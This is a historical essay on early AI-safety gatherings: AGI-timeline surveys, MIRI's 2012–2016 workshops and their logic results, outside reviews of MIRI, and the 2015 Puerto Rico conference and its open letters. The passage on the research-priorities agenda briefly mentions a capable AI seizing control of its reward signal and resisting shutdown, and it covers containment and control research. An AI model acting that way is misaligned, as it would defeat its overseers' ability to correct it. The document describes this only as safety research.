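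Müller raised a more basic doubt about whether anyone could do rigorous work on machines whose form nobody knew. Most proposals assumed that a superintelligence would be an agent with goals, but it might not be. Müller warned that the work risked looking "more like theological speculation than like science". Stuart Armstrong, Kaj Sotala and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh gave this worry some support when they examined five well-known sets of predictions about AI, including Omohundro's, and found them poor, especially the optimistic ones.

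The vocabulary was one sign of the distance from the Summits. Only one submission had "singularity" in its title or subtitle, and Müller judged the word "pretty much discredited in academic circles".

Few academics cited the articles at first. According to the usage figures for the *Journal of Experimental & Theoretical Artificial Intelligence*'s *Special Issue* (2014), none had more than two citations by June 2015. Readers had opened Omohundro's article 17,559 times, more than four-fifths of the total for all nine, and Goertzel's 52 times.

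### When did attendees expect human-level AI?

Organisers often polled attendees on when human-level AI would arrive. In the best-known survey, Müller and Bostrom asked four groups in 2012 and 2013 when machines would be able to "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". The groups were attendees of the paired Oxford conferences, attendees of a 2011 Thessaloniki conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence, and the hundred most-cited living AI authors they could find.

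| Survey | Replies | Response rate | Median year for a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI conference, 2009 | 21 | Unknown | 2040 (passing as human in conversation) |
| Winter Intelligence, 2011 | 35 | 41% | 2050 |
| AGI conference, 2011 | 60 | Under 30% | Not asked; nearly half expected AGI before 2030 |
| Thessaloniki attendees | 43 of 88 | 49% | 2048 |
| Oxford attendees, 2012 | 72 of 111 | 65% | 2040 |
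| Greek association | 26 of about 250 | 10% | 2050 |
| Most-cited authors | 29 of 100 | 29% | 2050 |
| Müller and Bostrom's four groups together | 170 of 549 | 31% | 2040 |

The surveys used different definitions. In 2009 the researchers asked about several milestones, and the median estimate was 2030 for doing the work of a third-grade pupil and 2040 for passing as human. The definition used at Winter Intelligence covered virtually all cognitive tasks, which made it stricter than Müller and Bostrom's.

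Polls at AGI conferences suffer from a strong selection effect, because researchers who think human-level AI is centuries away have little reason to attend. AI Impacts' *FHI Winter Intelligence Survey* makes this point about the 2011 meeting, whose attendees probably expected AI sooner than comparable experts did. Sandberg and Bostrom, who ran that poll, described their respondents in *Machine Intelligence Survey* (2011) as "an already self-selected group" and advised taking the results with a large grain of salt.

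Who chose to reply also distorted the results. The Oxford attendees knew the people sending the questionnaire and replied more than twice as often as the most-cited authors. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a keynote speaker at Thessaloniki and a long-standing critic of AI, refused to answer, calling the questionnaire biased and a waste of time. Müller and Bostrom tried to measure the distortion by pressing 28 people who had not replied, but only three then answered, too few to support a conclusion.

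The Oxford attendees supplied 72 of the 170 replies, or 42%, and their median was eight to ten years earlier than the other groups' medians. The headline figure of 2040 therefore depends heavily on their replies. The most-cited authors' replies alone would have given 2050, though that figure is also imprecise because so few of them replied.

The two groups differed more on what would follow human-level AI. The Oxford attendees gave a median probability of 90% that machines would far surpass humans within thirty years of reaching that level, against 50% for the most-cited authors. On average, the attendees also gave higher chances to both an existential catastrophe (24% against 8%) and an extremely good outcome (28% against 20%). So the conference seems to have selected for people who expected AI to matter enormously, for good or ill.

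Mills's *AGI-11 survey* reports an earlier poll in which about 85% of respondents at the 2011 AGI conference thought AGI would be a net benefit to humanity. This need not contradict the Oxford results, because the question allowed only "true" or "false". Someone with the average Oxford answers, about 53% for good outcomes and 36% for bad ones, would have ticked "true" while still thinking a catastrophe quite likely.

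The small groups' forecasts could still be right even though the samples were biased. In a 2023 survey of 1,714 authors from mainstream AI conferences and a journal, the median year for a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence was 2047, close to the small groups' forecasts a decade earlier. AI Impacts lists the survey's response rate as 15%. Progress since the earlier surveys has also fit the AGI enthusiasts' views better than those of the 41% at Dartmouth who said "never".

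### Did the meetings change minds?

No organiser appears to have asked the same people for their views before and after a meeting, so the evidence on whether the meetings changed minds is indirect. Most of it suggests that the AGI and Oxford meetings gathered people who already cared. Respondents at Winter Intelligence were split roughly evenly among those who had a "significant interest" in the subject, those who had studied it for a sustained period, and those who made it a major research focus. Müller and Bostrom polled the Oxford attendees about ten days after two days of talks on risk. The talks may have raised the attendees' estimates of catastrophe, but there are no earlier estimates for comparison.

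Some of the people building AGI had worried about it well before Oxford. *How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel, 2010) reports a survey of 21 people at the 2009 conference, 17 of whom were doing AI research. Four respondents put the chance of a bad outcome for humanity above 60%, regardless of who built the machine. Some computer scientists had been worried decades earlier. Müller and Bostrom quote a poll of 67 British and American researchers from the early 1970s, which included a question about machines eventually taking over human affairs. About half of those who answered that question called the risk negligible, and most of the others called it substantial.

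The Oxford meeting more likely contributed by getting AGI researchers and people worried about AI risk to talk to each other. Goertzel's community had invited criticism of its own project and stayed to hear it, and those worried about risk had to put their arguments through peer review. But the papers at that year's AGI conference give little sign that the AGI researchers had changed what they worked on.

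The AAAI panel is more likely to have changed minds, because Horvitz and Selman chose its members for their standing in AI rather than for an interest in catastrophe. Its published report was sceptical, and Horvitz was evidently curious about the question before he commissioned the study. But the panel gave mainstream researchers an official reason to spend months on a subject they could otherwise have ignored, and several returned to it. The Future of Life Institute lists both chairs on the scientific organising committee for its 2015 conference in Puerto Rico. Boden, Mitchell, Thomas Dietterich and David Parkes appear in the group photograph there, while Goertzel does not. Selman, who had helped write the sceptical report, gave a talk in the session on the intelligence explosion. However, the conference took place nearly six years after the panel met at Asilomar, and Bostrom's book and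 advances in machine learning may have done more than the panel to bring its members there.

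## What did MIRI's research workshops of 2012 to 2016 produce?

Before MIRI sold the Singularity Summit in December 2012, it had already tried out a replacement, a workshop of about a week that gave a few people with mathematical training a short list of unsolved problems to work on. Each workshop in 2013 opened with a day or two of tutorials on the problems, and the participants then worked on them together. Most of the problems belonged to agent foundations, mathematical research on how an idealised agent should reason, make decisions and trust its own successors.

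The one earlier meeting of this kind took place in March 2010, when Yudkowsky, Anna Salamon, Stuart Armstrong and two independent researchers, Wei Dai and Gary Drescher, met to discuss decision theory, the study of how a rational agent should choose. About a dozen others joined some of the discussions. The meeting led to a mailing list, and in MIRI's review of its 2013 research, Luke Muehlhauser credits that list with much of the later progress on the kinds of decision theory MIRI favoured. Most of this progress came from people who did not work at MIRI.

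The trial run, from 11 to 18 November 2012, had four participants: Yudkowsky, Paul Christiano of UC Berkeley, and Marcello Herreshoff and Mihaly Barasz, who both worked at Google. Christiano arrived with an idea about how a formal system could reason about its own beliefs. The group spent most of the week proving that one version after another failed. A day after the workshop should have ended, they found one that seemed to work. Muehlhauser says this success was the reason for holding more workshops.

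### The workshops of 2013 and after

| Dates in 2013 | Place | Participants | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3–24 April | Berkeley | 12 | Many open problems at once |
| 8–14 July | Berkeley | 8 | Self-trust, and probabilities for mathematical claims |
| 7–13 September | Berkeley | 11 | Decision theory |
| 23–29 November | Oxford | 11 | Same as July |
| 14–20 December | Berkeley | 13 | Same as July |

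MIRI used the long April workshop to find out which problems researchers could make progress on and which people were likely to contribute. Only five researchers stayed for all three weeks. MIRI's original plan, announced after the November trial, was for eight newcomers to join the first four participants for nine days, after which the four would continue alone.

The July group made less progress per day, and its main result was a warning. Ideally, a machine would grow more confident in a general mathematical claim as it checks more cases. According to MIRI's *Research Workshops*, the participants proved that this can fail. A method that eventually becomes certain of every true claim of the form "every number passes this test", where a computer can run the test, can end up giving zero probability to true claims of the form "for every number, there is another that passes this test with it".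 The twin prime conjecture, that there is always a larger pair of primes two apart, has the second form.

In December, participants worked on a related puzzle. If a machine has good evidence that exactly 90% of the numbers up to some huge limit have a certain property, it should be about 90% confident that an arbitrary number in that range has it. Benja Fallenstein explains in *Results from MIRI's December workshop* that the best earlier proposal, by Abram Demski, failed this test. Results from earlier workshops had taken a long time to appear even as drafts, so this group wrote up theirs in seven short technical reports during the week of the workshop and the days after it. MIRI notes that several of the reports built on the July and November workshops and on work that Christiano, Fallenstein and others did in between.

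Thirty-five different researchers took part in MIRI's workshops in 2013, and another seven people visited for a first day. Fifteen of the 35 had PhDs, nine in mathematics and four in computer science. Most were graduate students, postdocs or independent researchers, and only three held faculty posts. Three of the 35 were women.

MIRI opened workshop applications in June 2013 and had received 227 serious ones by the end of the year. It judged 60 applicants promising, and 23 of those attended a workshop that year. About half of the 23 had had little or no previous contact with MIRI. When MIRI asked first-time participants how happy they were to have come, their median answer was 8.5 out of 10, but this doesn't show whether any of them did research because of the workshop.

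In May 2014, nine veterans of earlier workshops met for nine days. MIRI then ran six introductory workshops for beginners in the summer of 2015, each lasting three days and attended by nine to eleven people. Three were on decision theory, two on logical uncertainty (how to assign probabilities to mathematical claims not yet proved or refuted), and one on how an agent can reason about a successor too intelligent for it to predict.

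The 2016 programme was broader. A colloquium series in May and June included workshops of 14 to 20 people on transparency, robustness, how to specify preferences to a machine, and how agents should deal with each other. From August to December, MIRI held three workshops on safety problems in current machine learning. It also held one in November where thirteen people, mostly veterans, returned to the older agenda.

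### A system that can describe its own beliefs

The November 2012 result concerns an obstacle that the logician Alfred Tarski described in the 1930s. A formal language that can express arithmetic can refer to its own sentences by giving each one a code number. Tarski proved that such a language cannot define its own truth, meaning that it has no formula that holds for a sentence's code number exactly when the sentence is true.

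To see why, suppose there were such a formula, True. One could then construct a sentence G equivalent to "True('G') is false". G would be true exactly when it is not true, which is the liar paradox.

This is a problem for anyone designing a machine that reasons about whether its own conclusions are correct. MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) describes two standard responses. The more popular one is to discuss the truth of a language's sentences only in a second, richer language, which needs a third, and so on. The other is to accept that some sentences are neither true nor false. But there is no way to test within the language which sentences those are, and many of them are not obviously paradoxical.

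Christiano's idea was to replace truth with probability. Let P(φ) be the probability that the system gives to a sentence φ, and let P("φ") be the system's own expression, inside its language, for that probability. The four researchers showed that the system can satisfy this reflection principle for any fractions a and b:

If a < P(φ) < b, then P(a < P("φ") < b) = 1.

If the system's probability for a sentence lies strictly between two values, the system is certain that it does. Because the inequalities are strict, the system can be slightly uncertain about the exact value, which avoids the paradox. One probabilistic version of the liar is a sentence H equivalent to "P('H') is less than 40%".

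- If the system gave H a probability of 20%, it would be certain that the figure lay between 10% and 30%. It would then be certain that H was true, and its probability for H would have to be 100%.
- If it gave H 60%, it would be certain that the figure lay between 50% and 70%. It would then be certain that H was false, and the probability would have to be 0%.
- The same reasoning rules out every value except exactly 40%. At that value, the system is certain that the figure is as close to 40% as anyone cares to ask, but not that it is exactly 40%. It can give a 40% chance to the figure being very slightly lower and a 60% chance to its being 40% or very slightly higher. Its probability for H is then 40%, as required.

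MIRI called this a "loophole" in Tarski's theorem. The limitation seems small, since a reasoner rarely needs to know its own confidence to infinitely many decimal places. But the proof relies on a fixed-point theorem, which shows that a suitable P exists without giving a way to compute it. The loophole is also narrow. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (2026) proves that arithmetic cannot define a probability function that agrees with the truth about all arithmetical sentences, because "has probability 1" would then define truth. The 2012 construction is compatible with this because it adds P to the language as a new symbol instead of defining it from arithmetic.

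Much of the credit for this result belongs to the workshop. Christiano had the idea beforehand, but there was no working version until the four had spent a week attacking it. The April 2013 participants then found an improved form of the principle.

Four years later, *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) presented a computable algorithm that assigns a probability to every statement in a formal language, including statements about its own probabilities, and refines those probabilities over time. It can learn to predict patterns among mathematical facts long before it has the resources to check them. For example, a reasoner that has seen many digits of pi should assign equal probability to a distant digit being a 5 or a 3.

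MIRI's workshops contributed indirectly to *Logical Induction*. Two of its five authors, Scott Garrabrant and Andrew Critch, had attended workshops before they worked for MIRI. Judging by its acknowledgements, the paper did not come directly out of any of the listed workshops. The conference version, *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), thanks people at MIRI's summer fellows programme and two local groups, one in Los Angeles.

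### Programs that cooperate by proof

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. They do better if both cooperate than if both defect, but whatever one player does, the other gains by defecting. Economists usually conclude that rational players who meet only once will both defect. From the 1980s onward, several researchers asked what would happen if the players were computer programs that could read each other's code.

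One early but fragile solution was a program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that adding a comment to one copy's code is enough to make the other defect. A program could instead predict its opponent's move by simulating it, but if the opponent does the same, neither simulation ever ends.

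In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) studied a more flexible program called FairBot. It cooperates if it finds a mathematical proof that its opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise it defects. As long as the proof system proves only true statements, no opponent can defect while FairBot cooperates.

The outcome is less obvious when two FairBots meet. Each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will, so mutual defection looks as consistent as mutual cooperation. Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic from the 1950s, determines which occurs. By this theorem, any formal system that includes ordinary arithmetic and can prove "if there is a proof of φ, then φ is true" can also prove φ.

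Let A stand for "FairBot 1 cooperates with FairBot 2", B for "FairBot 2 cooperates with FairBot 1", and □A for "there is a proof of A".

1. FairBot 2 cooperates if there is a proof that FairBot 1 does, so □A implies B. For the same reason, □B implies A.
2. Therefore, if A and B both have proofs, both are true: □A and □B together imply A and B.
3. A proof of the combined statement "A and B" provides a proof of each half, so □(A and B) implies □A and □B.
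4. Steps 2 and 3 together give: □(A and B) implies (A and B).
5. The system can prove step 4, and step 4 is the condition in Löb's theorem, with "A and B" in place of φ. So the system can prove "A and B".

Each FairBot therefore finds a proof that the other cooperates, so both cooperate. The programs don't have to be identical, or even written in the same programming language.

FairBot cooperates with a program that cooperates with everyone, even though it could gain by defecting. Barasz and colleagues therefore designed PrudentBot, which, before cooperating, also requires a proof that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. FairBot and PrudentBot pass this test, but an indiscriminate cooperator fails it. PrudentBot has to use a slightly stronger proof system for this test, one that assumes the ordinary system is consistent. Otherwise it could not rule out that FairBot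 would find a false proof that the defector cooperates.

This work was well under way before MIRI's workshops. Vladimir Slepnev had proved in an unpublished draft that two FairBots cooperate, and Patrick LaVictoire had worked on the wider framework. Participants at the April 2013 workshop improved on LaVictoire's work and turned it into the paper, and those at the September workshop developed it further.

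The paper had some reach outside MIRI. A version appeared at a workshop of AAAI's 2014 conference, according to *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022). The original FairBot can search through proofs of any length, which no real program can do, but Critch later proved a version of the result for programs with limited resources. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025), a paper on cooperation between AI agents, rederives FairBot's cooperation as an example of programs reaching a stable agreement.

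### Trusting a successor

Löb's theorem helps FairBots cooperate, but it causes problems for an AI trying to improve itself. LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* describes an agent that builds a similar or slightly better version of itself, which then does the same, like tiles repeating across a floor. The designers want every version to keep the original goals.

An agent that takes an action only if it can prove the action is safe might consider building a successor that would follow the same rule. The agent can't check the successor's actions one by one, because the successor will face situations the agent can't foresee. It needs a general guarantee that any action the successor proves safe really is safe.

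To give this guarantee for a successor that uses the same proof system, the agent must prove, for every action, "if there is a proof that this action is safe, then it is safe". But by Löb's theorem, a system that can prove this about an action can also prove that the action is safe. An agent with the full guarantee could therefore prove that every action was safe, including disastrous ones. To stay consistent, an agent can give the guarantee only for successors with weaker proof systems than its own, and those successors would have to build weaker ones still. MIRI calls this the Löbian obstacle.

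Yudkowsky and Herreshoff were working on the problem by 2009. According to *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, which introduces their paper on it, the November 2012 participants substantially refined the pair's research and the April 2013 participants refined it further. The paper gives methods for avoiding the obstacle in some simple settings. The April participants also improved a different approach by Fallenstein, but one of the December reports found that mathematical strength still declined in one version of it.

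The workshops did not solve the general problem. The paper gives only a crude extension to agents that reason with probabilities. It doesn't settle what rule such agents should use when modifying themselves, and it has no solution for agents with limited computing power. Researchers still work on these questions. *Working through a small tiling result* (Payor, 2025) suggests that an agent can approve a successor by proving that safety proofs will exist in the future, instead of proving safety directly. Payor adds that someone proposed the idea thirteen years earlier.

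People disagree about whether the obstacle matters for real AI. In the discussion of *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, one critic argued that the paper's model was one of perhaps ten billion equally plausible ones, so it was very unlikely to prove relevant. Yudkowsky defended the work with an analogy to chess. He argued that a method for playing perfect chess with infinite computing power is far from a working chess program, but someone who could not describe even that method would be too confused about chess to build a working program.

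The analogy is persuasive only if real AI systems will do something like a limited version of proof. Humans more or less trust their own future reasoning without proving anything about it, and a machine that weighs evidence about its own reliability might do the same. One of Open Philanthropy's advisers made this objection in 2016. Soares (2016), in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews*, agreed with most of it but thought the real disagreement was about how hard it would be to make a very capable AI safe without a principled understanding of how it reasons.

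### Hiring, exposure and progress

MIRI ran the workshops to find people to hire, expose more researchers to its research problems, and make progress on those problems. It did best on hiring. In his review of 2013, Muehlhauser expected to hire two of that year's participants in the first half of 2014, almost certainly Fallenstein and Nate Soares. Over the following years, at least seven people attended a workshop before joining the staff. The last column gives the date each person first appears as a MIRI researcher in MIRI's workshop list or in *Logical Induction*, so some joined earlier.

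| Researcher | First workshop | Affiliation then | At MIRI by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benja Fallenstein | April 2013 | University of Vienna | May 2015 |
| Patrick LaVictoire | April 2013 | University of Wisconsin–Madison | May 2015 |
| Andrew Critch | April 2013 | UC Berkeley | September 2016 |
| Abram Demski | July 2013 | University of Southern California | November 2017 |
| Nate Soares | December 2013 | Google | May 2015 |
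| Scott Garrabrant | May 2015 | UCLA | September 2016 |
| Sam Eisenstat | May 2015 | Twitter | November 2017 |

Some of them might have joined MIRI even without the workshops. Fallenstein and LaVictoire brought their own work on MIRI's problems to their first workshop, and the institute would probably have noticed them. Soares is a better example of the workshops' effect. Soares quickly learned the necessary mathematics using a page of recommended courses on MIRI's website, and so was able to attend in December 2013. Soares wrote one of that week's seven reports and was running the institute by 2015.

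The tutorials introduced about 35 people to problems they had not known well, but Muehlhauser admitted that this "didn't lead to as much independent Friendly AI work as I had hoped". The participants were bright, but almost all were under 30 and had published little. More experienced researchers would have known more of the related results and had more practice writing papers for peer review.

Every open problem that Yudkowsky had described turned out to have earlier related research, so MIRI could present these problems as ordinary logic, economics or computer science, and academics could study them without caring about AI risk. But Muehlhauser thought that people who did so tended to drift toward questions of no use for safety. That made it hard to recruit established academics, most of whom had their own reasons for choosing problems.

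A few people outside the institute did take up the work. Nik Weaver, a mathematician, wrote a response to the tiling paper and gave a tutorial on it on the first day of the December workshop. *Meditations on Löb's theorem and probabilistic logic* is by another outsider, who hosted a workshop in Seattle on MIRI's problems and developed an idea from it into a follow-up to Christiano's result. Other participants built careers elsewhere in AI safety, including Christiano, who was at OpenAI by 2017. The review was too early to count them, and it is hard to say how much a week-long workshop in Berkeley contributed to their careers.

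Muehlhauser's evidence for progress is that MIRI published roughly as much research on Friendly AI in 2013 as in its previous twelve years combined. But MIRI had published little before then, and 2013 was the first year it made publishing a priority. Muehlhauser added that, if unpublished work counted, Yudkowsky alone had made far more progress in those twelve years than MIRI and its workshops did in 2013. Of the three results above, only the one on probabilistic truth took shape mainly at a workshop. For the other two, the workshops brought people together to improve existing ideas and write them up. This was useful, but a visiting collaborator or a few long video calls might have achieved some of it.

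### What outside reviewers thought in 2016

Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, made the most thorough outside assessment of MIRI's research when it was considering funding the institute. It asked MIRI for five of its best results from the previous eighteen months. Four technical advisers, seven computer science professors and one graduate student reviewed the written papers. Daniel Dewey, a programme officer who had attended the Oxford workshop in 2013, spent about 100 hours trying to understand the research agenda. Two of the advisers, Christiano and Jacob Steinhardt, were on the list for the April 2013 workshop.

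The reviewers generally found the work "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive". Open Philanthropy compared the total output to what an intelligent graduate student might produce in one to three years without a supervisor. Its advisers also doubted that solving MIRI's research problems would be crucial for safety, especially if deep learning, which trains large neural networks on data, led to transformative AI within twenty years. Ten years later, the most capable AI systems all use deep learning, so that doubt is better supported now.

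One reviewer called the MIRI researchers "smart guys, but they have no real computer science sensibilities", while expressing enthusiasm for the general area. Another found gaps in a proof, and MIRI posted clarifications. An adviser wanted to know whether a given system was behaving reasonably now, and thought MIRI was wrong to focus on results about what happens after unlimited time.

The exception was a paper by Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar on getting a theorem-proving program to reason about its own proofs. Its outside reviewer considered it impressive work that relatively few computer scientists could have done. Fallenstein and Kumar had both attended the Oxford workshop in November 2013. Their paper is the kind of joint work the workshops were supposed to encourage, though the two may not have met there.

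MIRI (2016) acknowledged that the reviews were "generally negative" and called the criticisms reasonable. Its main defence was that two of the papers the reviewers disliked had led directly to logical induction, which was not yet written up. Soares conceded that neither paper was especially compelling alone. One gave a way to respect logical relationships between claims, and the other gave a way to learn patterns among claims. Trying to combine the two produced the better result. Before the reviews, Soares had given a 60% chance that outside reviewers would find one of these papers "meh".

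Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 after considering a two-year grant of $1.5 million a year. Its reasons for giving included MIRI's early work in explaining the problem of giving AI the right values, and uncertainty about its own judgement. A year later, it received a very positive review of logical induction from a leading machine learning researcher. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support* (2017) announced a further $3.75 million over three years, although the funder remained sceptical of the research given the balance of its advisers' opinions.

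These reviews provide little direct evidence about the 2013 workshops. All five results reviewed dated from 2015 and 2016, partly because Open Philanthropy wanted to judge newer staff and avoid work that Christiano had contributed to. The reviewers therefore did not assess the papers on probabilistic truth, robust cooperation or tiling. However, MIRI had recruited the research team that produced the later work largely through its workshops.

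### After the workshops

MIRI's list of workshops continues to July 2018, though the later ones lasted only two or three days. One in November 2017 compared MIRI's agenda with Christiano's approach to alignment. In 2018, according to Timelines Wiki, MIRI adopted a policy of keeping much of its research private by default, which made it harder for outsiders to build on its work. MIRI had also begun a new research push in 2017, but by the end of 2020 Soares had concluded that it had largely failed.

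MIRI (2024) announced that the agent foundations team, including Garrabrant, would leave at the end of June 2024 to work independently. Demski, who was on the team, wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024) that MIRI had "eliminated" the team as part of a change of strategy. MIRI now concentrates on policy and on warning the public. One employee, speaking personally in a discussion of MIRI's 2025 fundraiser, still called the team "a slam dunk at the time" and credited it with ideas that have become basic to discussions of agency in AI.

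Agent foundations now has meetings that MIRI does not run. Nora Ammann announced the first ILIAD conference, on the mathematical foundations of AI alignment, for more than 100 researchers in Berkeley in August 2024. Its topics included agent foundations. *Agent Foundations 2025 at CMU* invited 30 to 40 people to a five-day conference at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh in March 2025. Iliad's *Announcing* describes plans for a third conference in that series, for about 35 people in March 2026, on subjects including decision theory and logical induction. This is closer to the independent research community that Muehlhauser had hoped for in 2013, although the wider growth of AI safety probably contributed more to it than MIRI's workshops did.

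Iliad also planned a larger meeting in Berkeley for August 2026, with free tickets and room for 150 to 200 people. Participants would propose and lead their own sessions, instead of starting with tutorials on problems the host had chosen.

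## What followed from the 2015 Puerto Rico conference?

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) held its first conference, "The Future of AI: Opportunities and Challenges", in San Juan, Puerto Rico, from 2 to 5 January 2015. About 80 people came. MIRI's workshops had gathered young mathematicians to work on problems that MIRI had chosen, whereas FLI invited people who were already eminent and asked them what research would help. Jaan Tallinn, a founder of FLI, paid for the meeting, according to the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, which helped to organise it (CSER, 2015).

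### A guest list meant to reassure

The scientific organising committee had eleven members. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman came from DeepMind, Peter Norvig from Google and Eric Horvitz from Microsoft. The other six were professors, including Norvig's co-author Stuart Russell. Nobody from MIRI or from Nick Bostrom's institute in Oxford sat on the committee, though both sent people to the meeting. A computer scientist could accept an invitation from this group without seeming to join a fringe movement, which had been hard to do with the Singularity Summits.

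The programme the Future of Life Institute later published had four main sessions of three hours each. The first was about jobs and the economy. In the second, Hassabis and others discussed how and when someone might build human-level AI, and the organisers asked people to save questions about machines' goals and ethics for the afternoon. The afternoon session was called "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?" and had talks by Bostrom, Bart Selman, Tallinn and Elon Musk, with Eliezer Yudkowsky on the panel. The last morning was about law, including who should pay when a self-driving car kills someone, and Google's general counsel took part.

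Superintelligence was one topic among four, so an economist or a lawyer could come as an expert in a recognised subject. Both full days also included more than two hours after lunch for small groups to talk on the beach. Max Tegmark, the MIT physicist who led FLI, was open about wanting to sound constructive. The Christian Science Monitor's *Elon Musk spends $10 million to stop robot uprising* quotes him as saying that the founders avoided the name "Existential Risk Institute" because "we want to emphasize the positive". The newspaper's headline illustrates why the organisers kept journalists out. A professor who speculated about superintelligence in front of reporters could expect to be quoted beside a picture of a killer robot. But the secrecy also invited criticism, and Robohub (2015), a robotics news site, remarked that some would call the meeting "secretive".

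Several guests became more important later. Ilya Sutskever, then at Google, co-founded OpenAI with Musk and others that December. Paul Christiano, then a graduate student, later led alignment research at OpenAI. Daniel Dewey of Oxford joined Open Philanthropy, whose programme officer Howie Lempel was also in San Juan.

### What the letter asked for

The Future of Life Institute released an open letter on 11 January with more than 70 signatures, according to CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015). The four-paragraph letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), describes steady progress in AI, recommends more research on making capable systems "robust and beneficial", and says that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do".

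The text is very mild. Its strongest word for danger is "pitfalls", and it doesn't mention superintelligence or extinction. The signatories named no sum of money or deadline, proposed no limits on what anyone could build, and promised nothing about their own conduct. They also left out competition between companies. Anthony Aguirre, an FLI founder who attended the meeting, recalls in Magzter's *To Fear AI, or Not, That Is the Question* that the mood in 2015 was collegial, and that "giant companies competing with one another" did not yet exist.

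The substance is in a longer document attached to the letter, which Russell, Tegmark and Dewey drafted and attendees commented on. In the published version, Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016), in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, begin with short-term questions about unemployment, liability, privacy and autonomous weapons. They then divide the technical work into four parts:

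- Verification means proving that a system has the properties its designers specified.
- Validity means making sure that the specification was the right one. A robot vacuum cleaner told to collect as much dirt as possible could keep dumping its dirt and collecting it again.
- Security means preventing people from deliberately manipulating the system.
- Control means keeping humans able to correct the system after it starts running.

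The long-term agenda applies the same four headings to much more capable machines. Verification covers systems that modify themselves and the logical obstacle that MIRI's workshops had studied. Under validity, the agenda suggests that a machine might infer what people want by watching what they do, and warns that a very capable system could seize control of its own reward signal. Security now includes "containers" for AI systems that might misbehave. Control includes designing a system that will not resist being switched off, even though staying on would help it finish almost any task.

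Russell and colleagues argue that a non-negligible probability of such machines arriving is enough to justify a modest investment in this half of the agenda, much as a small chance of fire justifies home insurance. They add that few researchers would confidently call the probability negligible. To warn against confident denials, they cite Ernest Rutherford, who called nuclear energy "moonshine" less than a day before Leo Szilard conceived of the nuclear chain reaction.

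The Rutherford story only shows that experts can be wrong when they rule something out, and AI researchers had made the opposite mistake by promising too much early on. Those failed promises don't weaken the argument much, because it depends only on uncertainty. A better objection is that the research might not work as insurance. Someone could accept that superintelligence was possible and still doubt that research in 2015 would be of any use for machines whose design nobody knew, which was roughly Vincent Müller's worry in Oxford. The document doesn't really answer this objection, beyond listing problems that looked possible to work on.

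This structure let people who disagreed about superintelligence sign the same letter. A sceptic could endorse it for the sake of self-driving cars and treat the long-term part as a modest precaution. Yann LeCun of Facebook and Oren Etzioni of the Allen Institute for AI, both later prominent critics of worries about superintelligence, signed alongside Yudkowsky. So did Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who would become the best-known scientists to warn about superintelligence, and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. Of these signatories, only Yudkowsky is in the conference photograph, so the organisers reached well beyond the people they had hosted.

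Signatures grew to nearly 7,000 by the time *AI Magazine* printed *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), and FLI now counts 11,251. The magazine's editor found artists, filmmakers and futurists among the signatories, so the total is not a count of AI researchers, and the early names are more informative.

### A bolder letter about weapons

FLI published a second open letter that July, on weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention. GBH's *Researchers Warn Against Autonomous Weapons Arms Race* (2015) credits the idea to Russell, who presented the letter with Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales on 28 July at the IJCAI conference in Buenos Aires. According to Communications of the ACM (2015), the letter followed an April United Nations meeting on such weapons in Geneva, and Walsh hoped it would help the talks progress.

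The January signatories had asked for research, and the priorities document only raised the question of whether a ban on autonomous weapons could be defined and enforced. The Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015) called for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons "beyond meaningful human control". It exempted cruise missiles and remotely piloted drones, for which people choose the targets. Its main argument was that autonomous weapons, unlike nuclear weapons, would not need rare materials, so once a major power developed them they would become cheap and spread to terrorists and dictators. It also appealed to AI researchers' self-interest, warning that AI weapons could turn the public against AI as a whole.

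Many researchers who had signed something vaguer also signed the demand for a ban. Stop Killer Robots (2015), a campaign for such a ban, reports that 2,981 AI and robotics researchers and 17,190 other people signed. The signatories included Hassabis, LeCun, Etzioni, Norvig and Horvitz. Researchers were evidently willing to take a position on policy when the danger was concrete and most of them had no wish to build the weapons.

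The Puerto Rico meeting probably contributed to the 2015 open letter on autonomous weapons. One of its sessions dealt with military systems, and the meeting had brought Russell into close contact with FLI, which hosted the letter and checked signatures. But Russell and Walsh could have organised a letter without the meeting, and the UN talks gave them a reason to.

### Musk's $10 million

On 15 January 2015, FLI announced that Musk would give it $10 million for research on keeping AI beneficial. In the announcement, as quoted in Robohub's *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial* (2015), Musk explained the gift by pointing to the letter: "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important", though the letter does not use the word "safety".

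FLI opened grant applications on 22 January (Galef, 2015, *January 2015 Newsletter*) and received nearly 300. On 1 July it announced 37 winners, who would share about $7 million. The largest award, $1.5 million, went to Bostrom for a centre on AI strategy run jointly by Oxford and Cambridge. Some awards were much smaller, such as the $49,310 for Katja Grace's AI Impacts, which studies when advanced AI might arrive. Grace (2015), in *New funding for AI Impacts*, said this would pay for a part-time researcher for about a year.

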